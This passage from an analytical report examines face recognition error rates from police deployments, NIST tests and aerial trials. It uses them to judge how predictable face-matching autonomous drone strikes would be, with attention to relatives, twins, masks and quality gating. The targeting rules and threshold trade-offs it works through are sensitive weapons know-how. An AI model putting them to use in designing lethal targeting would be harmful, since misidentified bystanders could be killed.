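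| Force and period | Faces | Alerts | Known false alerts | False alerts per million faces | Wrong share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.5% |
| London, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 3.1% |
| Greater Manchester, 2025–26 | 988,024 | 416 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5% |

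Applying London's 2024–25 false-alert rate to the number of faces scanned there in 2026 gives a forecast of about 15 false alerts, and the log lists 17. That is a good forecast for a whole campaign, but an officer could not have used it to predict that the Wood Green deployment on 18 March would produce two false alerts when most deployments produced none.

In 2024–25, the share of alerts that were wrong was about six times as high in Western Australia as in London, but the rate of false alerts per face was only about twice as high. The remaining factor of three arises because London's cameras produced more correct alerts. London had 6.6 alerts for every 10,000 faces and Western Australia had 2.1, so each false alert made up a larger share of Western Australia's total.

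Longer watchlists probably explain much of London's higher alert rate. Its lists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 records, while The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* puts Western Australia's at just over 4,000 people. Alerts also became more frequent within a single force, Greater Manchester, as its lists grew. It had 2.4 alerts per 10,000 faces when its lists held about 3,000 records, and 4.6 when they held roughly 9,000 or more. The places changed as well, so we can't attribute the whole increase to longer lists.

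The share of alerts that are false can also depend on where the cameras stand. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's police scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, less than a third as many per face as in the trial overall. Wanted people may have been rarer at an agricultural show. If strangers there set off false alerts as often as elsewhere in the trial, one or two of the 15 alerts would have been false. That is about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent for the whole trial.

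The twofold difference per face is harder to explain, and it may be chance. If London and Western Australia had the same underlying rate, Western Australia would still have had nine or more of the combined 19 false alerts about 9 percent of the time. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026) quotes an earlier update on Western Australia, which gave 8 false alerts out of 209 after about 905,000 faces. At that point the gap with London was about eightfold per alert and threefold per face. The next 476,000 faces added one false alert, compared with about four expected at the earlier rate.

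If the difference is real, the size of the watchlist doesn't explain it. London compares each face with about four times as many records, so it should have had more false alerts per face, but it had fewer. Per comparison, Western Australia's error rate was about eight times London's 2026 rate. Biometric Update reports that the Australian trial used the NEC algorithm that the transport police also use and that London's police had commissioned tests of. A lower threshold, different cameras or poorer watchlist photographs could account for the gap. Western Australia Police Force calls its threshold "conservative" but does not give the number.

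### Oxford Circus in 2020 and 2026

On 27 February 2020 the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces from a camera van at Oxford Circus and compared them with a list of almost 7,300. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reports eight alerts, seven of them wrong. That is one false alert for about every 1,200 faces, some 250 times the rate in 2024–25. In its previous deployment, in Stratford two weeks earlier, the force had scanned 4,600 faces without an alert, so anyone forecasting from that result would have expected none at Oxford Circus.

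The force went back to Oxford Circus four times between February and September 2026. It scanned about 152,000 faces and got 38 alerts, none of them confirmed as false. At the 2020 rate, that many faces would have produced more than 120 false alerts. The 2020 results are therefore out of date as a measure of the technology. POST notes that a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory found a "substantial improvement" in accuracy. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force now uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64.

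The fall in errors is reassuring about face recognition but complicates prediction. The rate changed by a factor of hundreds when the software and settings changed, even though the force, the place and the method stayed the same. A measured error rate applies only to the combination of camera, list, software and threshold that was tested, so an armed force that changed any of them would have to measure again.

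Critics also use the 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus as their standard example of misleading statistics. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, objects that police divide false alerts by all the faces seen, which makes the technology look more accurate than it is. That method gives a false alert rate of 0.08 percent for Oxford Circus, while dividing by the number of alerts gives 87.5 percent.

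Both calculations are correct, but they serve different decisions. A shopper who wants to know her risk of a wrongful stop needs the rate per face. An officer responding to an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong. An operator deciding whether to launch a drone needs the expected number of people wrongly matched, which is the rate per face multiplied by the size of the crowd. The share of wrong alerts is a poor measure of the software because it also depends on how many wanted people are present. In the railway trial that share would be 100 percent, even though there was roughly one known error in half a million faces.

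### How far to trust the counts

These totals count an alert as false only if someone established that it was. London's 2026 log separately lists 49 alerts counted as true but unconfirmed. Officers may have lost sight of the person or never stopped them. Most of these alerts were probably right, as most alerts are. If all 49 were wrong, London's false alerts would rise from 17 to 66, or from 1 in about 270,000 faces to 1 in about 70,000. Greater Manchester has 17 unconfirmed alerts and two confirmed errors. If all 17 were wrong, the false share of its alerts would be 4.6 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

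Even confirmed errors are not always easy to count, and when there are so few, a single entry can double or halve the error rate. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports that Greater Manchester Police said its system had misidentified one person, a woman at the Manchester Marathon, in more than a million scans. The force's register has two confirmed false alerts, one on the day of the marathon and one on 7 November 2025. For a carnival on 8 August 2026, the register lists 20 alerts but classifies only 19.

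The denominators are also uncertain, because the Metropolitan Police's count of faces is an estimate and may include the same person twice if they walk past twice. In its report on 2024–25, the force cautioned that the ethnic breakdown of the ten false alerts rested on a very small sample, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

The low rates are still real. Even on the worst assumption about unconfirmed alerts, London's cameras raised a false alert for fewer than 1 face in 50,000 in 2026. London's rate also stayed roughly steady across two separate periods and millions of people. When the set-up stays fixed, false matches among strangers can evidently be rare, and a police force can forecast their yearly total reasonably well.

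In theory, a weapon could make even fewer false matches. London's 17 false alerts in 2026 came from roughly 83 billion comparisons, or about one error in 5 billion. At that rate, a drone searching for one face among 5,000 strangers would make a false match on about one mission in a million.

That figure is based on the assumption that a drone would match faces as accurately as the cameras on a police van. The police chose where to put their cameras, which photographs to put on the list and what threshold to use, and they could stop when conditions were bad. Greater Manchester's register includes a deployment in Eccles that scanned only 151 faces because of extremely poor weather. Days like that add very little to the totals, so the published rates mostly reflect conditions in which the police were willing and able to work. A drone would film from above while moving, perhaps at dusk, and its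 operator might have lowered the threshold to avoid missing the target.

Officers also checked the alerts before acting on them. The Metropolitan Police stopped only six of the ten people its system wrongly flagged in 2024–25, and spoke to those six for less than five minutes each. An autonomous weapon would have started an attack after each of the ten alerts. The checking doesn't by itself explain why the published counts of false alerts are low, because they include errors that officers caught.

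An error rate averaged over billions of comparisons also treats passers-by as random strangers to the people on the list. But a drone would often search for a man near his home, where the faces on the street may include his brothers and cousins. A rate of one error in 5 billion would badly understate their risk of being mistaken for him.

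## Look-alikes, relatives and twins

Brothers often have similar faces, so a face-recognition network tends to turn their pictures into similar lists of numbers. Unrelated people of the same sex, age group and ancestry also tend to get similar lists, though less similar than those of brothers. False matches are therefore more likely for people who resemble the target, especially his close relatives.

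The average false match rate in a test depends on which strangers the testers compare. If they draw pairs at random from a worldwide collection of photographs, about half the pairs will be of a man and a woman, and many others will be of people decades apart in age or from different continents. Software rarely confuses such people. NIST pairs people of the same sex, age and ethnicity when it measures a false match rate. Those comparisons are closer to the ones a drone would make when searching for a young man in his home town.

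### Sex, age and ancestry

Even with matched pairs, the false match rate varies widely between groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) gives results for a commercial system from 2023 at one fixed threshold, with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The system wrongly matched 1 pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

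A second chart in the talk covers men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries. The system wrongly matched one Ghanaian man to another in about 1 comparison in 1,550. It matched Ghanaians to Kenyans about once in 8,500 comparisons, and Ghanaians to Poles at most about once in a million. The risk to a crowd therefore depends on the target's face as well as on the crowd. Searching a crowd of 5,000 young men in Accra, this system would make about three false matches if its target were Ghanaian and almost none if he were Polish.

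A weapon would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower all these rates, but the gaps between groups could remain. An army that tested its drone on its own recruits might then measure a false match rate many times lower than the true rate among the people where it planned to fight. The gaps also differ between products. Grother notes that some Chinese systems have low false match rates on Chinese faces, probably because their developers trained them on many such faces.

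A British test shows how much the gaps between groups depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates a Cognitec program that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs for an unidentified suspect. At the setting the police use, the program found the right person in more than 99 percent of searches when that person's photograph was in the collection, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office also acknowledged that in some circumstances the program was more likely to return wrong people from certain groups.

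Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports significant differences by sex, age and skin colour at a threshold of 0.8. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives rates for a "lower setting", apparently the same threshold. When the person sought was not in the collection, the program still returned someone in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The average for Black people is misleading because the rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

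These rates come from version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the police were using when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's (2025) test, the Idemia program found every listed person and returned no false positives, in any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. The laboratory examined differences in false positives only below 3052, where some occurred. The program therefore treats groups equally at certain thresholds, but may not if a user lowers the threshold.

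Users have reasons to lower it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

### Eight of London's ten false alerts

London's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25, eight of whom were Black, the BBC reported. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

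Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a difference, but they can still be evidence of a large one. Suppose a quarter of the people who walked past the cameras were Black and everyone ran the same risk of a false alert. The probability that eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people would be about 4 in 10,000. If half the passers-by were Black, it would be about 5 in 100. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if Black people were roughly half of those scanned.

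Even a real difference may not come from the software alone. If many of the people on the watchlist were Black, the software compared each Black passer-by with more people who resembled them. Grother gives the example of a watchlist with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software falsely matches members of the smaller group with each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and members of the larger group once in 10 million. If 1,000 people from each group then walk past, the smaller group will have 200 false matches and the larger group 8.

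If a drone's watchlist contains only one face, that of a young Black man, nearly all the risk of mistaken identity falls on other young Black men, even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

A test can also find "no significant difference" because it had too few errors to show one. The laboratory found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity in its 2026 test of Corsight's live system, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. But only three people set off all the false alerts at a threshold of 55, too few to show whether the system treats groups equally.

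### Unrelated doubles

The risk falls mainly on the few members of a group who resemble the target. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software would on average confuse two strangers in a city of two million with any given target.

*Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Joshi, Rigau and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 pairs of unrelated doubles found by the photographer François Brunelle. In 16 of the pairs, all three recognition programs in the study grouped the two faces together. Brunelle had sought out doubles, so the result does not show how common they are. It is also easier for two faces to be grouped together than to pass a strict similarity threshold.

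Nobody seems sure how many of the remaining errors in large tests come from look-alikes. ROC, an American developer, raised the question in slides about NIST's tests on arrest photographs, and suggested identical twins, poor pictures and mislabelled photographs as other possible causes. Grother attributes some very high scores between supposedly different people, in searches of 12 million arrest photographs, to twins, siblings and labelling errors. In a labelling error, the police have filed one person under two names, so the software's match is correct.

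### The NIST twins test

Identical twins are the hardest case. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) tested 478 algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the images were high-quality portraits from the Twins Days festivals, where researchers photographed volunteers between 2010 and 2018. The other 2,478 were lower-quality images of 152 same-sex pairs from US travel and immigration records.

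The testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it would falsely match 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. They then counted how often it matched one twin to the other. Five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results on the festival portraits:

| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, same sex | 0.01% (fixed by the threshold) |
| Fraternal twins, brother and sister | 2.9% to 16.2% |
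| Fraternal twins, same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

An identical twin was thus about 10,000 times as likely as a stranger to cause a false match. Real software behaves almost like the imaginary twin drone, which always mistakes its target's twin for the target.

Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms with better general accuracy were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. The software gave twins over 60 lower similarity scores than young twins, but their scores usually still passed the threshold for a match. A threshold high enough to separate twins would have made the software miss so many genuine matches that it would be useless.

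One algorithm, aigen-002, falsely matched only 47.5 percent of identical twins in festival portraits, but it missed about 1.4 percent of genuine matches in arrest photographs, compared with 0.2 percent for the leading algorithms. Its advantage with twins did not carry over to the everyday immigration pictures, which included both identical and fraternal twins. There it falsely matched 72 percent of pairs, much like its competitors.

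The figures for fraternal twins are less certain than those for identical twins because same-sex fraternal twins accounted for only 6.7 percent of the festival images, and brother-and-sister pairs for 2.8 percent. The festival comparisons also used pictures taken on the same day, which may have made twins look more alike than they would in photographs taken years apart. About 85 percent of the participants were white, so the test can't show whether the rates differ by ancestry.

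NIST has since set up a separate track for twins, which Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* describes as a demonstration. In June 2026, Grother still listed twins among the exceptions to his claim that leading software succeeds on good, recent pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that software could use fine skin texture, which differs even between identical twins. This would require a frontal portrait with at least 120 pixels between the eyes. Half of the immigration pictures had 42 or fewer, even though an official had aimed the camera at a cooperative traveller. A moving drone would rarely do better. Fingerprints and irises separate identical twins much more reliably, but a drone can't easily read either.

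Twins are common enough to matter in a campaign. By Grother's figures, identical twins make up about 0.7 percent of people in the United States, 0.5 percent in West Africa and 0.3 percent in East Asia. If an army hunted 1,000 men in West Africa, about five would probably have been born with an identical twin. The army could predict that number without knowing which five men they were, or whether their brothers were still alive and living nearby.

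Ordinary brothers, fathers and sons are far more numerous, and much less is known about them. Hanaoka and colleagues left out festival pictures labelled as siblings, parents or children. Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as other full siblings do, but they are also the same age, so a rate of about 80 percent probably overstates the risk for a brother ten years younger. Apple puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million, but says only that the chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike.

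### Five relatives in a crowd of 5,000

A few relatives can outweigh thousands of strangers. In the earlier example, a drone looked for one man among 5,000 passers-by, with a false match rate of one in a million and 0.005 expected false matches. Suppose now that five of the passers-by are his relatives, and that each has a 2 percent chance of a false match. The figure is invented. It is far below the rates for fraternal twins because the threshold here is much stricter and most relatives are not the same age. The expected number of false matches is then

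(4,995 × 0.000001) + (5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105

The risk has risen about twentyfold, from one false match in 200 such crowds to about one in ten. Five of the 5,000 people account for 95 percent of the risk, because each is 20,000 times as likely as a stranger to set off the weapon.

Alerts also become less trustworthy. If the drone has a 90 percent chance of spotting its target when he is there, the relatives change the share of alerts that are right as follows:

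| Chance that the target is there | Right alerts, strangers only | Right alerts, with five relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 10% | 95% | 46% |

The worst case is a search of the target's home street on a day when he is away, because his relatives are still there and every alert would be wrong. The operator's usual remedy is better intelligence about where the target spends his time. This can make the problem worse, because it will often lead the drone to places where his relatives are too, such as his house, his mosque or church, or a family wedding.

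Improving the software's performance on strangers would barely reduce false matches in this case. If the rate for strangers fell to one in a billion and the rate for relatives stayed at 2 percent, the expected number of false matches would fall only from 0.105 to 0.1. A stricter threshold would lower both rates, but the operator would need to know how much the rate for relatives fell, which a test on strangers can't measure.

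### What the operator would need to know

To forecast the risk around one target, an operator would need to know roughly how many people of the same sex, age group and ancestry the drone will scan. The operator would also need to know whether the target has a twin, brothers or grown sons who will be in the area during the search, and the false match rates for such relatives, measured with the same software, threshold and kind of picture.

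An intelligence service that has watched a man for months may know his family well, while one that has only a name, a photograph and a tip about a market may know nothing about them. The same weapon is therefore much more predictable for the first service than for the second, and no test of the weapon would reveal this difference.

Armies could also give the drone pictures of the relatives. It would compare each face with the target's record and with theirs, and attack only if the face was clearly closer to the target's. With t for the threshold and m for a safety margin, the rule would be

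attack only if s(target) ≥ t, and s(target) − s(relative) ≥ m for every relative on the list

Otherwise the drone would abstain. This should work fairly well for an ordinary brother, whose face will usually score higher against his own record than against the target's. It should also protect an identical twin, but the mission would fail. Scores between identical twins are nearly as high as those between two pictures of one person, so the drone would have to abstain from attacking either man.

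The list protects only the people on it. Suppose it includes four of the five relatives and prevents nine in ten false matches for those four, but omits a cousin nobody knew about. The expected number of false matches falls from 0.105 to about 0.033, and the cousin accounts for 60 percent of what remains. An operator who believed the list was complete would estimate the remaining number at less than half its true value.

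Extending the list to every known civilian in the district would cover more people, including unrelated doubles, but make the drone abstain more often. Suppose each added record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring close enough to the target's own face to block a correct match. Five such records would block about 0.5 percent of correct matches, but 5,000 would block more than 99 percent. A smaller margin would block fewer but weaken the protection. A short list of close relatives and known doubles therefore looks more practical than a register of the population.

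No armed force is publicly known to use such a list. To build one, an army would have to collect pictures of people because of their family ties. It might do this to spare a fighter's relatives, but it could later use the pictures to track them down. The rule also depends on a clear view of the face. If the brother has a scarf over his mouth and nose, he may score about as high against the target's record as against his own.

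## Hidden faces and distant cameras

A scarf hides some of the features that distinguish brothers. Apple warns, in a passage Grother quotes, that the risk of a false match is higher for twins and look-alike siblings, and rises further if the phone accepts masked faces. A picture also loses detail when the person turns away or moves, the light is bad, or the camera is far away or overhead.

A mask usually leaves only the eyes, brows and forehead visible. When the head turns, one side of the face disappears and the rest changes shape in the image. Blur and distance both remove fine detail. A face 60 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 12 pixels wide at 50 metres through the same lens. Shadow hides features, and overexposure turns skin into a flat white patch. In an image taken from above, hair and forehead take up more space, and the eyes, nose and mouth look squashed together.

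### How a poor picture changes the scores

All these defects tend to lower the score a person gets against his own record, so missed matches become more common. They can either lower or raise his scores against other people's records, so false matches may become rarer or more common.

Grother's slides show that both error rates rise at a fixed threshold as the head turns to the side. In another example, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels is scored as highly similar to a picture of someone else. A typical older passport image, at 640 by 480, has 400 times as many pixels. NIST also mentions anecdotal reports of false matches from overexposed pictures.

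This probably happens because the network always produces a full list of numbers, however little of the face is visible. When the image shows few details that distinguish the person, the numbers partly reflect the blur, the angle or the scarf, so two people whose photos share one of these features can end up with similar lists.

A high score on a poor picture can therefore mislead. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more often the software declares one for the right person than for a stranger:

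strength of a match = (probability that s ≥ t for the same person) / (probability that s ≥ t for different people)

Suppose that on clear pictures the software recognises the right person 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches one stranger in a million. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 900,000. On poor pictures, it might recognise the right person 40 percent of the time and wrongly match one stranger in 10,000, which gives 4,000. These figures are invented, but they show that a match on a poor picture could be 225 times weaker as evidence than one on a clear picture, even if both had a score of 0.9.

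### Masks and scarves

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) measured both kinds of error for masked faces. They digitally added masks to photographs of travellers entering the United States, then used 152 algorithms to compare these photographs with portraits from immigration applications.

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3 percent of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. With the largest mask, which hid around 70 percent of the face, they missed about 5 percent. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1 percent of unmasked faces missed 10 to 40 percent of masked ones. These results are six years old, and algorithms were already improving quickly. Some developers submitted new versions during the pandemic that had a tenth of the miss rate of their earlier ones.

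False matches usually became slightly rarer when the enrolment picture showed a bare face and only the new picture was masked, but when both were masked, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rate roughly constant.

An intelligence service may have only a picture of its target with a scarf over his face, and the people around him may dress the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 strangers in the earlier crowd have covered faces, and the software's false match rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 for them. The expected number of false matches is then

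(4,000 × 0.000001) + (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.104

compared with 0.005 if nobody's face is covered, including the target's in his enrolment picture. That is about the same increase as the five relatives caused.

The masks in this test were added digitally, and the travellers were mostly looking at the camera. A real scarf slips, folds and casts shadows, and its wearer may be looking elsewhere. The test also compared pairs of pictures, so its results only roughly indicate how masks affect searches of a long watchlist.

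### Turned heads and moving people

Software has become much better at recognising turned heads. In 2021, Grother and colleagues wrote that a few algorithms had reached a long-sought milestone, matching a side view to a frontal portrait. Grother has since tested software on pictures of himself, searching for his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked it first, with a high score, even when he had turned his head by 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could do the same with a full profile and with a picture of his head pitched at 55 degrees.

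These pictures are all of one man, and most of the algorithms still failed on a few others of him. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition should work. One version allows the head to turn or tilt only 5 degrees from straight ahead. The software often works far outside these limits, but an operator has less reason to rely on it there.

Recognition has also improved on video of people who are not posing. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from 2015 with the best from 2024.

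| Setting | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% |
| News footage of celebrities | 62% | 20% |

The celebrities were harder to recognise because they often faced well away from the camera and their enrolment pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. The software missed a fifth of them even though the test allowed 100 false positives on this footage, compared with 10 on the concourse.

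Video helps because the software needs only one good view. Hom and colleagues counted a miss only if no part of the clip produced a match, but they also counted a false positive if any part of the clip matched a stranger to someone else. A drone that checked every frame would likewise have many chances to wrongly match each bystander.

### Recognition from the air

At long range, moving air of uneven temperature distorts the picture, as it does above a hot road. Hom and colleagues found that software could recognise cooperative people through a long lens at 300 metres, even in very turbulent air. From 650 metres, accuracy was much lower.

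The public evidence closest to a drone's task probably comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. Its teams collected video from up to 1,000 metres away, including from drones up to 400 metres high.

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) used these videos to test FarSight, a system that recognises people by face, walk and body shape. The threshold allowed false alerts for 1 percent of people not on the list. In distant or elevated views with a visible face, FarSight's face recognition missed 57.1 percent of listed people, down from 69.7 percent for an earlier version. When the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable, it missed 82.5 percent. Adding walk and body shape reduced the misses to 44.9 percent for visible faces and 69.3 percent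 for unusable ones.

A false alert rate of 1 percent is very high for a weapon. In 2026, London's police cameras had a confirmed false alert for about 1 face in 270,000, with watchlists roughly 20 times as long as FarSight's list of some 880 people. If FarSight's rate scales with the length of the list, a list of one person would lower it to roughly 1 in 88,000. At that rate, there would be about one false match for every 18 crowds of 5,000 strangers. Making false matches rarer would require a higher threshold, which would make the system miss even more of its targets.

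FarSight did better in a comparison run by NIST, where it missed 32 percent at the same false alert rate. Two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 percent, and another BRIAR team's system missed 54 percent. Much of FarSight's improvement over its earlier test probably came from having more good portraits among the enrolment pictures and a shorter list. An army with only a shaky video of its target should expect results closer to the first test.

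Software can try to repair a picture before comparing it. On a smaller version of the BRIAR test, FarSight's repair step cut misses only from 52.4 to 49.9 percent. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) describes a method that generates an artificial frontal view from a picture taken at an angle. Such methods can make a face look clearer without adding true information about the person. Liu and colleagues warn that repair software may invent features and so change whom the picture appears to show.

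Tests on drone pictures can also be less realistic than they sound. The frontal-view method was tested on DroneFace, which contains no drone footage. According to *BirdsEye-RU* (2026), DroneFace's makers used a camera on a stick, up to 5 metres high, to photograph 11 people standing still with neutral expressions. A good result can show that a method is promising, but 11 people are too few to establish a false match rate of one in a million.

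People can also disguise their faces deliberately, and *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) notes that neither BRIAR nor FarSight evaluates resistance to spoofing.

### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

Discussions of face recognition in war often give an error rate of 20 percent or more for poor pictures. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, apply this rate to photographs taken in motion or without a clear background, citing the February 2024 edition of NIST's test of one-to-many searches.

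In the 2021 edition, Grother and colleagues report that even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20 percent on pictures from ATM-style kiosks for registered travellers. The kiosks' cameras were not designed for face recognition. They often cut off part of the face, and many travellers had their heads tilted well down. In this passage, the researchers do not attribute the errors to movement or the background.

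The figure also concerns failures to find a person who is in the database. Reading it as a false match rate would imply that a drone wrongly matches one bystander in five, a gross overestimate. As a forecast of misses, it could be far too low, or too high, because error rates vary among poor pictures. FarSight's face recognition missed more than half of the people in its harder test, while the best software missed only 5 percent on the concourse.

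### From the test site to the street

A test result may not carry over to new settings, even when the test includes difficult pictures. FarSight's developers trained it on video of 3,194 people, much of it from the same collections that supplied the test videos. The people in the test were different, but the system had already learned from similar cameras, places and weather. It might do worse in a city that none of the teams had filmed.

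Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* lists weather, motion blur and crowd density among the conditions that standard tests usually leave out. An army that tested its drone in June on bareheaded soldiers would learn little about how it would perform on a street in January, when people wear hats and scarves and the sun is low. A new camera could also change the results by sharpening, compressing or exposing its pictures differently.

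Some of these effects are hard to anticipate. Ngan and colleagues found that many algorithms made more errors on black and red masks than on light-blue and white ones, for reasons they could not identify. An operator who had tested the software only on pale scarves would have little reason to expect trouble with dark ones.

Operators can notice a miss, because the drone comes back without having found a man who was known to be there. A rise in false matches is much harder to notice. If the rate went from one in a million to one in 10,000, a drone that scanned 1,000 strangers would still produce no false match about nine times out of ten. The operator could fly several missions in the new conditions before discovering that the rate had risen.

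### Refusing to decide

The main remedy is to make the system abstain when a picture is too poor. A quality checker scores each picture before the comparison, and the system discards any that score below a set threshold. Some checkers look for particular defects, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) tests how well software detects them. The defects tested include sunglasses and motion blur (Biometric Update, *NIST updates biometric image quality assessment evaluation seeks feedback*). Misses fell sharply when testers used the company secunet's software to discard the worst pictures.

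That result supports using quality checks, but it provides little evidence about false matches. In its slides on picture quality, NIST sets strangers' scores aside and judges a checker by how well it predicts low scores for the right person. A weapon would need a checker that also removed the pictures most likely to give strangers high scores. Testers would have to measure separately whether it did.

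Abstention also makes the weapon less effective. If 30 percent of sightings pass the bar and the system recognises the target in 90 percent of those, its chance of recognising him at any one sighting is

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

or 27 percent. Three sightings would raise the chance to 61 percent if they were independent. They often won't be, because a man who wears a scarf at noon will probably still be wearing it at one o'clock.

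The benefit can be much larger than the drawback. Suppose the drone sees the target once among 5,000 strangers, and 30 percent of all sightings give clear pictures. The error rates for clear and poor pictures are the invented ones used earlier.

| Setting | Chance of recognising the target | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| No quality check | 55% | 0.35 |
| Only clear pictures pass | 27% | 0.0015 |
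| Checker also passes 5% of poor pictures by mistake | 28% | 0.019 |
| Bar lowered to let in half the poor pictures | 41% | 0.18 |

A perfect check halves the chance of recognising the target but removes more than 99 percent of the false matches, though it cannot protect the target's identical twin. If the checker wrongly passes one poor picture in 20, as in the third row, false matches become about 12 times as common as with a perfect check, and almost all of them come from the checker's mistakes. The operator therefore needs to know the checker's error rate as well as the recogniser's.

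A drone that usually abstains is easy to predict in one sense, because a forecast of no attack will be right on most missions. The operator also needs to know whom it will hit when it does attack, and abstention makes that more predictable too. In the example, if the target has a 90 percent chance of being present, 58 percent of alerts are right without a quality check and 99 percent are right with a perfect one. The check keeps the software closer to its test conditions.

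However, the time and place of the attack become harder to predict. The drone may follow a man for an hour without a usable picture, then get one when he takes off his scarf to greet his children. The risk of a false match also shifts toward people who look up at the noise of the drone, because this gives it the clear frontal picture it needs. Someone who keeps his head down will rarely pass the check.

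### Pressure to lower the bar

An operator tempted to lower the threshold after repeated misses may lower the quality bar instead. In the example, accepting half the poor pictures raises the chance of recognising the target from 27 to 41 percent, a gain he would probably notice within a few dozen missions. It also makes false matches more than 100 times as common, but he would still expect only about one false match in every six crowds. He might not recognise even those as mistakes, because the weapon would have reported a match each time.

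Distance adds to the pressure to accept poorer images. Flying closer gives a clearer picture, but it also makes the drone easier to hear and shoot down. A commander who wants to keep it high may lower the required image quality instead. He could justify each small reduction by pointing out that the previous one had caused no known error.

When a face search finds no one, police investigators can lower the match threshold. Grother's slides describe this procedure for Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. In the slides, a search at a threshold of 45 finds no one, and lowering the threshold to 42 produces two possible matches. An investigator compares each with the original picture and looks for other evidence before acting. An autonomous weapon with the same lower threshold would attack the first person whose match score reached it.

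## Whether a human check makes the outcome predictable

An army could have a person check each match before an attack, as police investigators should do before an arrest.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare two imagined missions. In scenario A, an elite unit sets out to kill person X. A drone scans the area, its software matches a face to X's record, and the unit's commander orders the attack. In scenario B, an armed drone is set to kill person Y when she is alone in a secluded place, and it attacks as soon as its software matches her face. To isolate the question of identity, they assume that both people are lawful targets, that the need is urgent, that nobody expects excessive harm to civilians, and that nothing short of killing would remove the threat.

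The paper finds no legal difference between the two cases if the commander in scenario A acts on the match at once. The outcomes are also equally predictable, even though only the drone in scenario B is an autonomous weapon. A commander who approves every match merely adds a delay, and a false match kills the same stranger in both cases. If the unit can corroborate the match, the operator would need to predict only how often a checker will approve a wrong match, instead of whom the software will match. The checker would also have a picture that did not exist at launch.

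Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe human involvement as the main safeguard against unreliable matches, and probably the only one for now. But they expect this to change, and see "no logical reason" to prefer human confirmation once software outperforms people even in poor field conditions. They also suggest that a human check is already unnecessary if the pictures are good and the software exceeds the human recognition rate, which they put at 97.53 percent.

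### The 97.53 percent benchmark

Their footnote for this number cites a 2017 trade-press article, Biometric Update's *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*. It reports that a Chinese company's software scored 99.60 percent on a test called Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 97.53 percent for humans.

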